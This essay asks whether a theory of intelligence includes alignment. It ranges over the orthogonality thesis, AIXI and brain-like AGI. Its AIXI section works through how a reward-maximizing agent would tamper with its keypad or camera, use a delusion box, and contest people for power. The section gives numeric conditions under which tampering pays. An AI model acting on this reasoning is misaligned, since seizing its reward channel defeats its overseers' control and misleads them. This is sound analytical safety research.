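# Would knowing how to design intelligence tell us how to align it?

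## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system try to do what its designers or users intend. Capability is how well a system can perform tasks or achieve goals, whatever they are. Most AI research aims to improve capability, and its long-term target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the range of intellectual work that people can. If researchers knew how to design such a system, would they also know how to make it try to do what they intend?

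Concern about AI alignment is as old as the field. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Russell (2022), who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, interprets this in his essay *If We Succeed* as a warning about machines that pursue fixed objectives at odds with human benefit. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, date the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016 and find that it now has at least three meanings. Some researchers call a system aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks people give it. Others ask whether it worsens harmful social trends, and a third group asks whether a very powerful system would steer the world towards outcomes nobody wants.

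One meaning of alignment settles the question by definition. If a system counts as misaligned whenever its output falls short of the most competent output possible, then alignment is part of capability, and anyone who has mastered capability has also mastered alignment. The word "try" in the definition above prevents this. A cleaning robot that tries to mop the floor and floods the kitchen is aligned but incompetent. The line is a bit fuzzy in practice. Designers intend a chess program to win, so a faster chip makes it do more of what they intended. But the chip changes how often the program succeeds without changing its goal.

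### Two ways to miss the intended goal

Designers usually convey a goal through a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and so tells a learning system what to pursue. (Where lower scores are better, engineers call it a cost function.) In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people supply the objective and the machine does the rest. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, is the clearest case. The learner looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

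E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on; γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less; and E means the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The expression puts almost no restriction on r, so a designer can choose almost any reward and use the same learning procedure to try to maximize it.

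The specification problem is how to write an r that captures what people mean. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell imagines a household robot that finds hungry children and an empty fridge, and puts the cat in the oven for dinner. Nobody told the robot that the cat mattered, because no parent would think to say it. The robot's objective therefore gives the cat no value, and a better planner would only find more plans that exploit the omission. A designer can state the whole objective in an artificial setting such as a simulated Go board, but Russell thinks there is very little chance of stating it completely and correctly outside such settings.

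The generalization problem can arise even when the reward function is perfect. Suppose a family trains a robot to fetch slippers and rewards it only when it brings them. In their flat the slippers are always by the front door, so "bring the slippers" and "bring whatever is by the front door" fit the training equally well. When the family moves house and keeps the slippers under the bed, the robot may find its way around easily but bring back an umbrella that was by the front door. It is still skilled, but it pursues a goal other than its training objective. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the dangers of AI, lists both kinds of failure among the sources of misalignment, as "specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralization".

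The two problems need different remedies. The slipper reward was already right, but the training situations were too alike to distinguish the two goals, so improving the reward would not have ruled out the umbrella. Complete control over what a robot learns would not have saved the cat, because the designers would still have given the robot a flawed objective.

### What "knowing how to design intelligence" can mean

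The phrase covers at least three sorts of knowledge, and people in this debate often slide between them.

A *training recipe* is knowledge of how to produce a capable system by training, without knowing how the result works inside. An early example is DQN, a neural network that researchers at Google DeepMind built. It learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the instruction to raise the score, with no built-in concepts of aliens or bullets. Quanta Magazine reports that within hours it played better than people. Its builders could have repeated this result without knowing what the numbers inside the finished network were doing.

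*Mechanistic understanding* is knowledge of the steps by which a particular system turns inputs into outputs. The programmer who writes a traditional chess program has this understanding. The program looks about a dozen moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and picks the move that leads towards the best one. Its world model (the part of a system that predicts how the world behaves and responds to actions) is the rules of chess. The programmer can also point to its goal, which is in the rule that scores positions. Reversing the sign of that rule would make the program play to lose. A trained neural network has no parts labelled as its world model or its goal. Interpretability, the research that works out what a trained network computes by examining its internals, tries to identify such parts after training.

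A *formal theory of intelligence* is a mathematical definition of what an ideal learner or agent does. The idea that a rational agent chooses whatever action maximizes expected value goes back to the seventeenth century, and in the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from axioms about consistent preferences. Such a definition may be useless as a guide to building an agent. Russell told Quanta Magazine that rational behaviour, strictly defined, means optimizing over the entire future of the universe. By his estimate, travelling to a conference to give a talk takes about 1.3 billion physical actions, and no computer can plan that far ahead one action at a time.

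Someone can easily have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. DQN's builders had a recipe and didn't need to know the mechanism, and decision theorists had a definition long before anyone could build very capable machines. The chess programmer understands one machine thoroughly but has learned very little about how to build a general one. "We know how to design intelligence" could be true in any of these senses, and each may help alignment differently. Mechanistic understanding looks most useful for the generalization problem, since someone who can find the robot's learned goal can check whether it concerns slippers or doors. It is much less obvious how it would help anyone write down what a household wants.

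### Four possible relations

The connection between design knowledge and alignment could take several forms:

- Design knowledge is enough. Whoever knows how to build the system also knows how to give it the intended goal.
- Design knowledge is needed but not enough. Nobody can align a system they do not understand, and understanding it still leaves work to do.
- Alignment can be worked out without design knowledge, by methods that hold whatever is going on inside the machine.
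- A full theory of alignment would itself reveal how to build intelligence.

The last of these claims, that a theory of alignment would reveal how to build intelligence, is easy to confuse with the claim that alignment needs design knowledge, since both imply that anyone who has solved alignment also knows how to build intelligence. They differ on the order of discovery. If alignment needs design knowledge, researchers must first get that knowledge from somewhere else. If a theory of alignment would reveal the design, they could start with alignment and learn how to build intelligence from it, which would be a problem for anyone hoping to make AI safer without speeding up its development.

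Some existing theory looks like alignment worked out independently of how to design intelligence. Russell describes "assistance games", in which a human knows the reward function and a robot must maximize it without knowing it. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the human might have, and revises those probabilities as it watches the human act. One result is that a robot uncertain about the human's preferences never has an incentive, on balance, to stop the human from switching it off, because the human reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot is about to do something the human doesn't want. The mathematics of the game does not specify how the robot sees or plans.

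The independence is only partial, though, because the robot must infer preferences from behaviour, and people make mistakes. If a machine watches someone lose at chess and assumes the player is perfectly rational, it will conclude that the player wanted to lose. Russell writes that to avoid such conclusions, the machine has to account for how people actually think, including how they break large goals into smaller ones. At least this approach to alignment therefore requires a theory of human intelligence, whether or not it also requires a theory of machine intelligence.

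### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known argument that intelligence does not bring good goals with it is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have "more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, an extremely intelligent machine could have no aim except to count the grains of sand on an island.

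Bostrom includes the hedge "more or less" to allow for exceptions he considers minor. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that can rewrite itself and badly wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

A more serious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and want to do it. Bostrom replies that an agent could be superb at planning while lacking whatever further faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. He can say this even if such facts exist and fully grasping them moves people to act. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may well be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. The reply depends on a narrow definition of intelligence, and a critic can fairly prefer a richer one.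 But the critic can't then infer that a machine with only the narrow kind will be decent, and the narrow kind is enough to make a machine powerful.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones a given method of building AI makes likely. Similarly, a deck of cards can be in any order, but a new deck usually comes sorted. Bostrom notes that a machine copied in detail from a human brain might inherit that person's motivations, provided the copying did not corrupt them. A method of building AI could strongly favour humane goals or bizarre ones, and the thesis would be true either way. So it can't settle the dispute over whether a system that learns to understand human values will come to share them.

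Bostrom also says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be practically easy to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even for someone who knew how to construct "the intelligence part". That leaves mostly open how the problem of building intelligence relates to the problem of giving it a goal. A ship's speed and heading vary independently, yet a person designing the rudder needs to know something about the hull. The thesis does weaken the idea that knowing how to design intelligence is automatically enough to align it. If the same intelligence can serve many goals, knowing how to build it does not by itself settle which goal it will have, though knowledge of a particular construction method might, if that method reliably produces particular goals.

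### The comparison with bridges

Russell objects to separating the design of AI from its alignment. In talk slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2017), he writes that a civil engineer says "I design bridges", not "I design bridges that don't fall down". Staying up is part of what a bridge is for. He thinks researchers should likewise stop defining AI as building machines that optimize whatever objective they receive, and define it as building machines that benefit people. Under that definition, someone who could build only misaligned systems would not yet know how to build AI.

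The history of bridges only partly supports him. According to USENIX's *Learning from other fields*, a quarter of the iron truss railway bridges of the 1800s failed. Their builders knew how to design them in some sense, since three quarters of the bridges stood. Bridges became reliably safe later, as engineers studied failures, added redundant parts and built to carry three to six times the calculated load. If AI follows the same path, we will build capable systems first and learn to make them dependable later, after some accidents.

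A bigger problem with the comparison is the phrase "calculated load". A bridge engineer knows what the bridge has to do before designing it. The engineer can look up the weight of the trains and add a margin of safety by designing the bridge to carry three or more times that weight. No comparable number exists for what a family wants from a household robot, and it is hard to see what building to three times the intended goal could mean. Defining success for an AI system is a large part of the unsolved problem.

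The comparison fits the generalization problem better. There the goal is clear, and the worry is whether the system will keep to it under conditions its makers never tried. This is like worrying whether a bridge will stand in a wind nobody tested for, and testing more widely and studying failures seem like the right sort of response. But unlike a bridge, a capable planner searches for any route to its objective, including routes its designers overlooked.

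### Whether values can come last

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that the technical method engineers choose limits which values they can put into an AI. He therefore rejected the idea that engineers can build the intelligence first and leave somebody else to choose its values later.

The reward formula above shows how this could happen. It adds up scores over time, and the goal is the largest total. That suits a value like "more healthy patients is better" but fits badly with "never lie to a patient, whatever the benefit", because enough reward elsewhere in the sum can outweigh any finite penalty. An engineer can try to prevent this with an enormous penalty or a separate constraint, but adding a constraint already changes the method. Learning goals from observed behaviour has a different bias. Russell told Quanta Magazine that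 a machine might be able to learn human values to the extent that behaviour reveals them. A value that people hold sincerely but seldom act on would leave little evidence in their behaviour.

Deference to people is perhaps the hardest value to add late. Suppose a designer who is unsure of the right objective averages the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and gives the result to an ordinary optimizer. Russell points out that this works only if the machine can never learn more about which candidate is correct. If it can ask, watch, or wait for correction, the averaged objective gives the wrong answer because it places no value on finding out. He proposes rebuilding search, planning, reinforcement learning and the rest of the field on the assumption that the machine does not fully know its objective.

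If that is right, engineers who finish the intelligence first may have to redesign part of it to fit the values. But this doesn't mean alignment must wait for a complete theory of intelligence. Anyone who knows that a system will maximize a sum of rewards can see that the formula fits absolute rules awkwardly. That requires fairly little knowledge of the design, and the knowledge is available before anyone builds the system.

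## AIXI: a complete mathematical definition of an ideal agent

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that tries to collect as much reward as it can in a world it starts out knowing nothing about. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the agent's beliefs. No computer can run AIXI, but the formula defines what it would do in every situation. This makes AIXI an unusually clear test of whether a complete definition of an intelligent agent includes alignment. If it does, we should be able to find the alignment in the formula.

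Hutter thought that AI researchers had never properly defined the problem they were trying to solve, and he offered AIXI as the missing definition. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he asks the reader to imagine unlimited computing power. It would make perfect chess trivial, because a program could check every line of play, but it wouldn't make driving a car trivial, because nobody has written down exactly what the driving problem is.

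### The formula in three steps

At each step, the agent outputs an action a, then its world sends back an observation o and a numerical reward r. The observation and reward together form a percept e. The history h is the list of all actions and percepts so far. The exchange ends at some final step m.

The first step is to weigh the possible worlds. AIXI treats every computer program as a guess about the world it is in: a program q reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. AIXI drops every program that would have printed something other than the percepts it has actually received. It then adds up the survivors, giving each a weight that depends on its length ℓ(q) in bits:

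w(h) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q), summed over every program q that reproduces h

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Suppose only two programs fit the evidence, one of 10 bits and one of 13. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so AIXI gives the shorter one a probability of 8/9 and the longer one 1/9. Ray Solomonoff proposed this prediction method in 1964. It keeps every explanation that fits the evidence and gives simpler ones more weight.

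The second step turns these weights into predictions. If the agent takes action a after history h, the probability that it receives percept e is

P(e | h, a) = w(hae) / w(h)

where hae is the old history with a and e added to the end. Say the action is pulling a lever. If the 10-bit program prints a reward of 1 in response and the 13-bit program prints 0, AIXI expects a reward of 8/9. (Some programs stop printing partway through, so the probabilities can add up to less than 1.)

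The third step is to choose. Let V(h) be the largest total of future rewards that AIXI can expect after history h:

V(h) = max over a of Σ P(e | h, a) · (r + V(hae))

The sum runs over every possible next percept e, r is the reward contained in e, and V is zero after step m. The formula refers to itself because the value of acting now depends on how well the agent can act next, and so on up to step m. AIXI takes whichever action a achieves the maximum.

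AIXI explores without a separate term for curiosity because its calculation already includes the benefit of learning. Pulling an unfamiliar lever may bring no immediate reward and still be worthwhile, because the result removes some programs from the sum and lets the agent choose better afterwards.

### How complete the definition is

AIXI is uncomputable because no algorithm can work out, for every program, whether it will ever print a given history. Hutter's cut-down version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to length l and lets each run for time t, which takes on the order of t · 2^l operations per step. For programs of 100 bits, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word stored as text, 2^l is about 10^30. Other approximations need less computation. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one of them learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a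 simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is ideal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average, when the average uses AIXI's own weights. It does not earn the highest reward in every individual world. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how a bad choice of language can make AIXI follow a fixed policy forever even though a better one exists. This can happen if the language gives a very short program to a world where any departure from the policy ends all reward. As long as the policy earns tolerable reward, AIXI never departs from it, so it never finds out that doing so would not end all reward.

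So the definition isn't quite complete even as a theory of intelligence, because someone still has to choose the language. But it is complete enough that we can ask what it contains about goals.

### Where the goal enters

The goal is in the letter r, which arrives from outside as part of the input. The formula puts no condition on what produces it. A doctor with a keypad could send the rewards, or a thermometer, or a device that counts grains of sand, and not one symbol would change. Here Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is simply a feature of the notation. (Animals are different in that the machinery that produces reward is inside their own brains.)

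Hutter wrote in 2003 that AI systems should aim to be useful to humans, but that we usually don't know the environment or the right utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is) in advance. He proposed that people send the agent its rewards, since they will eventually be its environment and want to dictate "what is good and what is wrong". AIXI then learns from experience what earns reward.

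This leaves the specification problem with the people at the keypad. It also adds a new problem, because the agent's world contains the keypad.

### Why an ideal agent might seize the reward channel

Suppose a supervisor rewards a warehouse robot at every step through a keypad. Doing the job earns the robot 0.9 a step. Prising open the keypad takes five steps, during which it earns nothing, but afterwards a jammed key sends 1 a step for good. If n steps remain, the job pays 0.9n in total and tampering pays n − 5. Tampering wins when

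n − 5 > 0.9n, that is, when n > 50

| Steps remaining | Total from the job | Total from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 15 |
| 50 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 90 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 995 |

The same rule leads the robot to work diligently over 20 steps and to tamper over 100, without any malfunction at step 51 or resentment towards the supervisor. If there is no final step and rewards are discounted by the factor γ from the reinforcement learning formula, tampering earns more total discounted reward once γ is above about 0.979.

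The example assumes that the robot knows tampering will work. Suppose instead that it thinks tampering will succeed with probability p, and that a failed attempt uses up only the five steps, after which it returns to the job. The attempt is then worth making when n > 5 + 45/p. At p = 0.1 that means more than 455 steps. A long enough horizon makes even a very unlikely success worth trying for, so at p = one in a million, a robot with 50 million steps ahead of it should still try. If the supervisor would respond to a failed attempt by switching the robot off for good, p must be above 0.9 however long the horizon.

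Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the argument about AIXI-like agents in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and its world. The box runs any program the agent gives it and can replace whatever the world sends. They conclude that a reward maximizer will program the box to output the maximum reward at every step. According to the reference page *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had made a similar argument before them.

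They also work out how sure the agent must be that such a box exists before it will use it. Let p be that probability and r̄ the average reward the agent expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least p. Leaving it alone gives at most p · r̄ + (1 − p), assuming the maximum reward in every world without a box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 0.91 if r̄ is 0.9.

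Changing the agent's goal does not necessarily help. Ring and Orseau gave one agent a goal defined by its observations, and it could use the box to produce the observations that counted as success. An agent that valued correct predictions could feed itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that valued learning about its environment had no use for the box, since it would learn nothing from a signal it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that this knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for AGI. That seems premature, because even if the agent behaved as designed, very few people want a machine that seeks knowledge without caring about them.

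In a further variation, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reward maximizer behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because it gets the false reward only while its code is intact.

### The assumptions behind the argument

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to suspect a delusion box. In a later paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne try to explain how an agent would come to care about the channel. They argue that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never separate the message from what the message is about. If people send a large reward because something pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

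*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular account of the same argument in The Conversation, uses the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. So far, the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent can test which one determines its reward by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. When it does, the reward matches the paper. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees. Because something could always interfere with the camera, no amount of protection is enough, and the agent ends up competing with people for every available joule of energy.

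Several assumptions hold this up:

- The agent is good at working out what its actions lead to, including what produces its reward.
- It has no strong built-in conviction that the box matters and the camera doesn't.
- It plans rationally over a long period, so it runs an experiment when the result could be valuable.
- Some experiment of this kind costs little reward.
- An agent could gain enough power to secure its reward, and a sufficiently advanced one would beat people in a contest for it.

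AIXI satisfies the first and third assumptions almost by definition. The assumption about built-in conviction is less secure, because AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs. For an agent that has seen only chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a much shorter program than "reward comes from a memory cell in a computer on Earth that records wins". If the difference is 20 bits, the longer explanation starts out about a million times less likely. The difference should shrink for an agent that already needs a detailed model of the physical world to do its job, such as a warehouse robot. No theorem about AIXI can establish the assumption about power, because that assumption is about the world rather than the formula.

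The argument is conditional, so a designer could try to avoid its conclusion by changing one of the assumptions. One option is to make the agent shortsighted. The warehouse robot would behave with a horizon under 50 steps, but it would then be useless for work that takes longer to produce a reward, and the designer would have to know the number 50 beforehand. Giving the robot the full reward of 1 for honest work would also remove its incentive to misbehave, but only while it is certain the rewards will continue. Cohen and colleagues discuss shortsightedness and other proposals, such as imitating people and avoiding risk, and have concerns about all of them.

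### Repairs within the same formalism

The formula makes it fairly easy to see what to change. The problem arises because AIXI maximizes a reward it receives as input, so most repairs have the agent judge outcomes in some other way.

Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends calculating utility from the agent's model of the world as the natural way to avoid wireheading, in which an agent captures its own reward signal. A robot that values stocked shelves, as represented in its model, gains nothing from a jammed key, because its model shows the shelves still empty. The method needs an accurate model, but Hibbard answers that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

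Even in an accurate model, somebody has to find the shelves. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, which may predict every percept perfectly without containing any part that a designer could label "shelf". Defining a utility function over a model's contents therefore requires some mechanistic understanding of that model, which AIXI's definition does not provide.

Daniel Dewey proposed value learners in 2011. A value learner does not have a single utility function. It has a pool of candidates and a rule that gives each candidate U a probability in light of the history. In place of total reward, it maximizes the expected value of

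Σ P(U | h) · U(h), summed over every candidate U

where h is now a whole history up to the end. Suppose the robot gives 0.7 to "the shelves should be full" and 0.3 to "the shelves should be full and the aisles clear". It will usually clear the aisles too, if that costs little, since it loses nothing under one candidate and gains under the other. Rewards become evidence about what people want, and destroying the evidence does not change what they want. A jammed key would tell the robot nothing about the shelves.

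The difficulty moves to specifying P(U | h), the rule that links evidence to goals, including its prior probabilities. Observation will eventually contradict a wrong belief about the weather, but it may never contradict a wrong belief about which utility function is correct, because no percept comes labelled with its true value. If the prior gives substantial weight to "whatever the keypad sends is good", the agent is again partly a reward maximizer, and by Cohen and colleagues' argument no amount of data will correct this. Dewey's framework can use a good prior, but it doesn't include a method for writing one.

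Another approach keeps reinforcement learning but changes what the agent has an incentive to influence. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when an agent gains by tampering with its reward process. The same method can identify changes to the objective that remove this incentive. A designer can therefore check on paper whether the structure of an objective gives the agent a reason to tamper.

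In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) rebuilt AIXI so that it can maximize almost any utility function over complete histories, with or without rewards. They did this partly because they think letting users specify the utility function separately may be desirable for alignment. They prove that an optimal plan exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference. To show why this condition matters, they describe an agent that receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward slightly, so no plan is optimal.

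Programs that stop printing leave some probability unassigned. One interpretation is that this missing probability is the chance that the agent dies. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always choosing action 1 is worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. Another interpretation is that the missing probability represents ignorance, in which case the agent assumes the worst continuation. The choice of interpretation affects what the agent does, and Wyeth and Hutter do not claim to have settled it.

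Their result allows many more goals, but it doesn't specify one or by itself prevent tampering. A history consists of actions and percepts, and the percepts can be false. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had a utility function over observations, and it still used the delusion box.

### An agent inside its own world

AIXI is outside the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is running his brain. A real machine is part of its world, so its processor can overheat and its own actions can change its code.

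AIXI cannot represent this properly. It considers only computable worlds, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of those worlds contains it. The formula also assumes that the same rule will choose the actions at every later step. An agent that reasons this way cannot represent the possibility that a hammer blow to its hardware would end its reasoning. It might learn from experience to avoid minor damage, but it could not learn from a fatal blow because it would no longer be running.

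The obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions with the same programs that predict its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this joint AIXI, and they show that it can fail to learn even a trivial world. In their example, each percept repeats the action, yet for a certain uncomputable sequence of actions, the agent's predictions never become reliably correct. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes this in worlds without randomness, but it is unknown whether it helps in random ones. The failure also depends on choosing the actions to be as confusing as possible. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions itself, so it is still unknown whether it would behave sensibly in practice.

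Wyeth and Hutter prefer an older proposal, reflective AIXI. It came from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied idealized agents in the hope of making real ones understandable. They built it around a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device, and answers randomly when any definite answer would contradict itself. The oracle gives the agent and the worlds it considers equal computing power, so a world can contain the agent. But reflective AIXI still gets its goal from outside. It also still has unlimited time to think, so it is unclear how it would treat the chance to improve its own code, which matters mainly to an agent that is short of time.

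### How much the theory helped

On a generous reading, AIXI let people find serious failures on paper, long before anyone had a general agent that could fail in those ways. Some of the results are theorems, such as joint AIXI's failure to learn. Others are weaker. Ring and Orseau describe most of theirs as "statements" backed by "arguments", and Cohen and colleagues' conclusion depends on assumptions about the world. But to use the formula, researchers had to say exactly where the goal enters, which made the weakness hard to miss. They also needed to know very little about the design, only that the agent plans to maximize a number that arrives through a channel it can affect. They didn't have to work out how to compute AIXI first.

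The unfavourable reading is that after more than two decades, the designer still has to supply the goal. It took the form of a reward in 2000, a probability distribution over utility functions in 2011, and a continuous utility function over histories in 2025. Some of these forms are safer than others, which is progress. But a complete answer to how an ideal agent should pursue a goal contains almost nothing about which goal to give it, and I find no symbol in the formula that could provide that answer.

 

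AIXI shows only that a formal theory of intelligence can leave the goal open. Someone who believes that design knowledge is enough can reasonably reply that AIXI isn't design knowledge in the relevant sense, because nobody can build it.

The main objection to the tampering results is that AIXI is uncomputable, and what holds for an uncomputable agent may not hold for a real one. Ring and Orseau defend their choice by arguing that only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes it useful for studying the limits of computable ones. This argument works well for limits on performance, because if AIXI can't do better than a certain score on average, a weaker agent with the same beliefs can't either. But tampering is a choice of strategy, and a weaker agent might never discover it, or might happen upon a crude version that AIXI would reject.

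AIXI also differs from the systems companies now train in how it uses reward. It calculates expected reward every time it acts, whereas ordinary training uses reward only to adjust the numbers inside a neural network, so the generalization problem can arise. AIXI can't have that problem because its objective is written into its definition, so the theory offers little help with it. Wyeth and Hutter note that frontier systems are now trained mainly by predicting the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning still plays an important role.

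The gap may be narrower for some systems than for others. An agent learning a series of unfamiliar games must infer from its rewards what counts as success in each, and an agent that does this well is already reasoning about where reward comes from. The tampering argument therefore looks stronger for agents that keep learning from reward after deployment than for those that stop learning before it.

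## The human brain: how it learns and where its goals come from

AIXI is given its goal from outside, while people are born with drives that their goals develop from. Babies want milk and warmth, and most of them grow up to want their friends to be happy as well. The brain is also a working system, whereas AIXI can never be run. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, argues in *Two Subsystems* (2026) that researchers who understood the brain well enough to copy it would by default get its intelligence without the concern for others they might expect to come with it. He thinks the two depend on different parts of the brain, and that people who want a capable machine have little reason to copy the part responsible for kindness.

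### A part that learns and a part that steers

More than 90% of the brain by volume belongs to what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem. It includes the cortex, which handles most complex thought, along with the hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes says its connections start with roughly random strengths, so at first its outputs are useless and might just make the animal twitch. Experience then adjusts the connections, much as training adjusts the numbers in an artificial neural network. Eventually the subsystem has a world model and can plan with it.

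The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of the rest, which he calls the steering subsystem. Genes specify its circuits, some of which run reflexes such as vomiting and goosebumps, while others send training signals, including reward, to the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks the squirrel cortex and the human cortex are roughly similar learning machines that receive different rewards. To simplify a lot, the squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts in autumn, and the human brainstem rewards people for gaining social status.

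Each subsystem needs its own way of processing sensory input. For a mouse, a dark shape expanding overhead often means a bird is coming, and the mouse has to run the first time it sees one. Genes cannot wire this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex has yet to learn what birds look like and it is impossible to predict which of its neurons will represent them. The reaction depends on a separate visual area in the brainstem, which can detect the dark shape from birth.

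Byrnes rejects the similar-sounding old theory of a primitive "lizard brain" with a modern brain on top, because the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems half a billion years ago. But he thinks flexible intelligence needs a large learning subsystem. The telencephalon, a region that mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs.

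The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is contested. In *New Version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes lists likely opponents, including the evolutionary psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, whose tradition holds that evolution built specialized mental modules into the brain. If they are right, copying the cortex might also copy some innate human social understanding, and intelligence would be harder to separate from human motives than Byrnes supposes.

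### Whether every motive starts in the steering subsystem

Byrnes argues that compassion and the desire for justice come from ancient circuitry near the base of the brain, as hunger does. He points out that if programmers set the reward of MuZero, a game-learning program, to zero whatever happens, it will act randomly forever and never start fighting for justice. He also cites rodent studies that found small groups of hypothalamus cells that drive aggression and others that drive parenting and sociability. Finally, he appeals to the philosopher David Hume's principle that facts about how things are cannot by themselves establish how they ought to be. On this argument, a cortex that only predicts what its senses will report learns only facts, so its goals must come from elsewhere.

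The MuZero example shows that this sort of learner needs some reward, but not that kindness needs its own reward. A child rewarded only with food and warmth might learn to be kind because kind children get fed. Byrnes would agree, but he wouldn't count that kindness as concern for others, since a child who is kind only for the food has no reason to stay kind once the food is secure. That seems right to me, and it matters more for a machine that may one day be able to get what it wants without anyone's help.

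### Three classes of innate drive

By an innate drive, Byrnes means a component of the reward function that the steering subsystem supplies. A wish to get out of debt isn't one, because it depends on a learned concept of debt. He sorts the possible drives by whether a machine would need them to become intelligent:

| Class of drive | Possible examples | Found in people? | What he expects in AGI |
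|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for intelligence | Curiosity, attention to people and language | Yes | Developers include them, because the system fails without them |
| Other human drives | Sympathy, guilt, sense of fairness, hunger, fear of spiders | Usually | Developers omit them unless someone works out how they function and argues for them |
| Invented by programmers | Raising a bank balance, designing a better solar cell | No | Developers include them by default |

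AIXI needed no separate curiosity, but a newborn learner can't do AIXI's calculation. Byrnes therefore expects a machine to need a curiosity drive early in training, though its makers could perhaps turn the drive off once the machine had learned from experience that finding things out is useful. The machine's curiosity might also need direction, because otherwise it could spend all its time finding deeper and deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Human newborns seem to have brainstem circuits that direct their attention to faces and speech, and he thinks an AGI will need something similar.

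The invented drives worry him most. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to make money and rewards it whenever a certain bank balance rises. This reward is easy to code, and it works while the AI is too weak to do much except trade sensibly. A more capable AI would find that it could also raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking the bank. This is the specification problem again, and the early success makes it worse by giving the programmer good reason to trust the reward.

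### The evidence from people who lack some social instincts

Byrnes predicts that developers will copy the learning subsystem, add the few drives it needs to work, and fill in the rest of the reward function with whatever makes their demonstrations impressive. Nobody yet knows how the brain's circuits for sympathy work, and developers can build a capable machine without finding out. They would then have an intelligent system with no concern for people. This prediction depends on social instincts being unnecessary for intelligence, and most of his evidence for that comes from unusual people.

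Byrnes's main example is high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. They understood science, technology and other people, and could carry out elaborate plans. If an AI could do everything they can, he writes, we would call it AGI without hesitation. They could also work out what was honourable or just if they tried, but the answers didn't motivate them. He also cites an anecdote from Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, in which attempts to teach psychopaths empathy only made them better at faking it.

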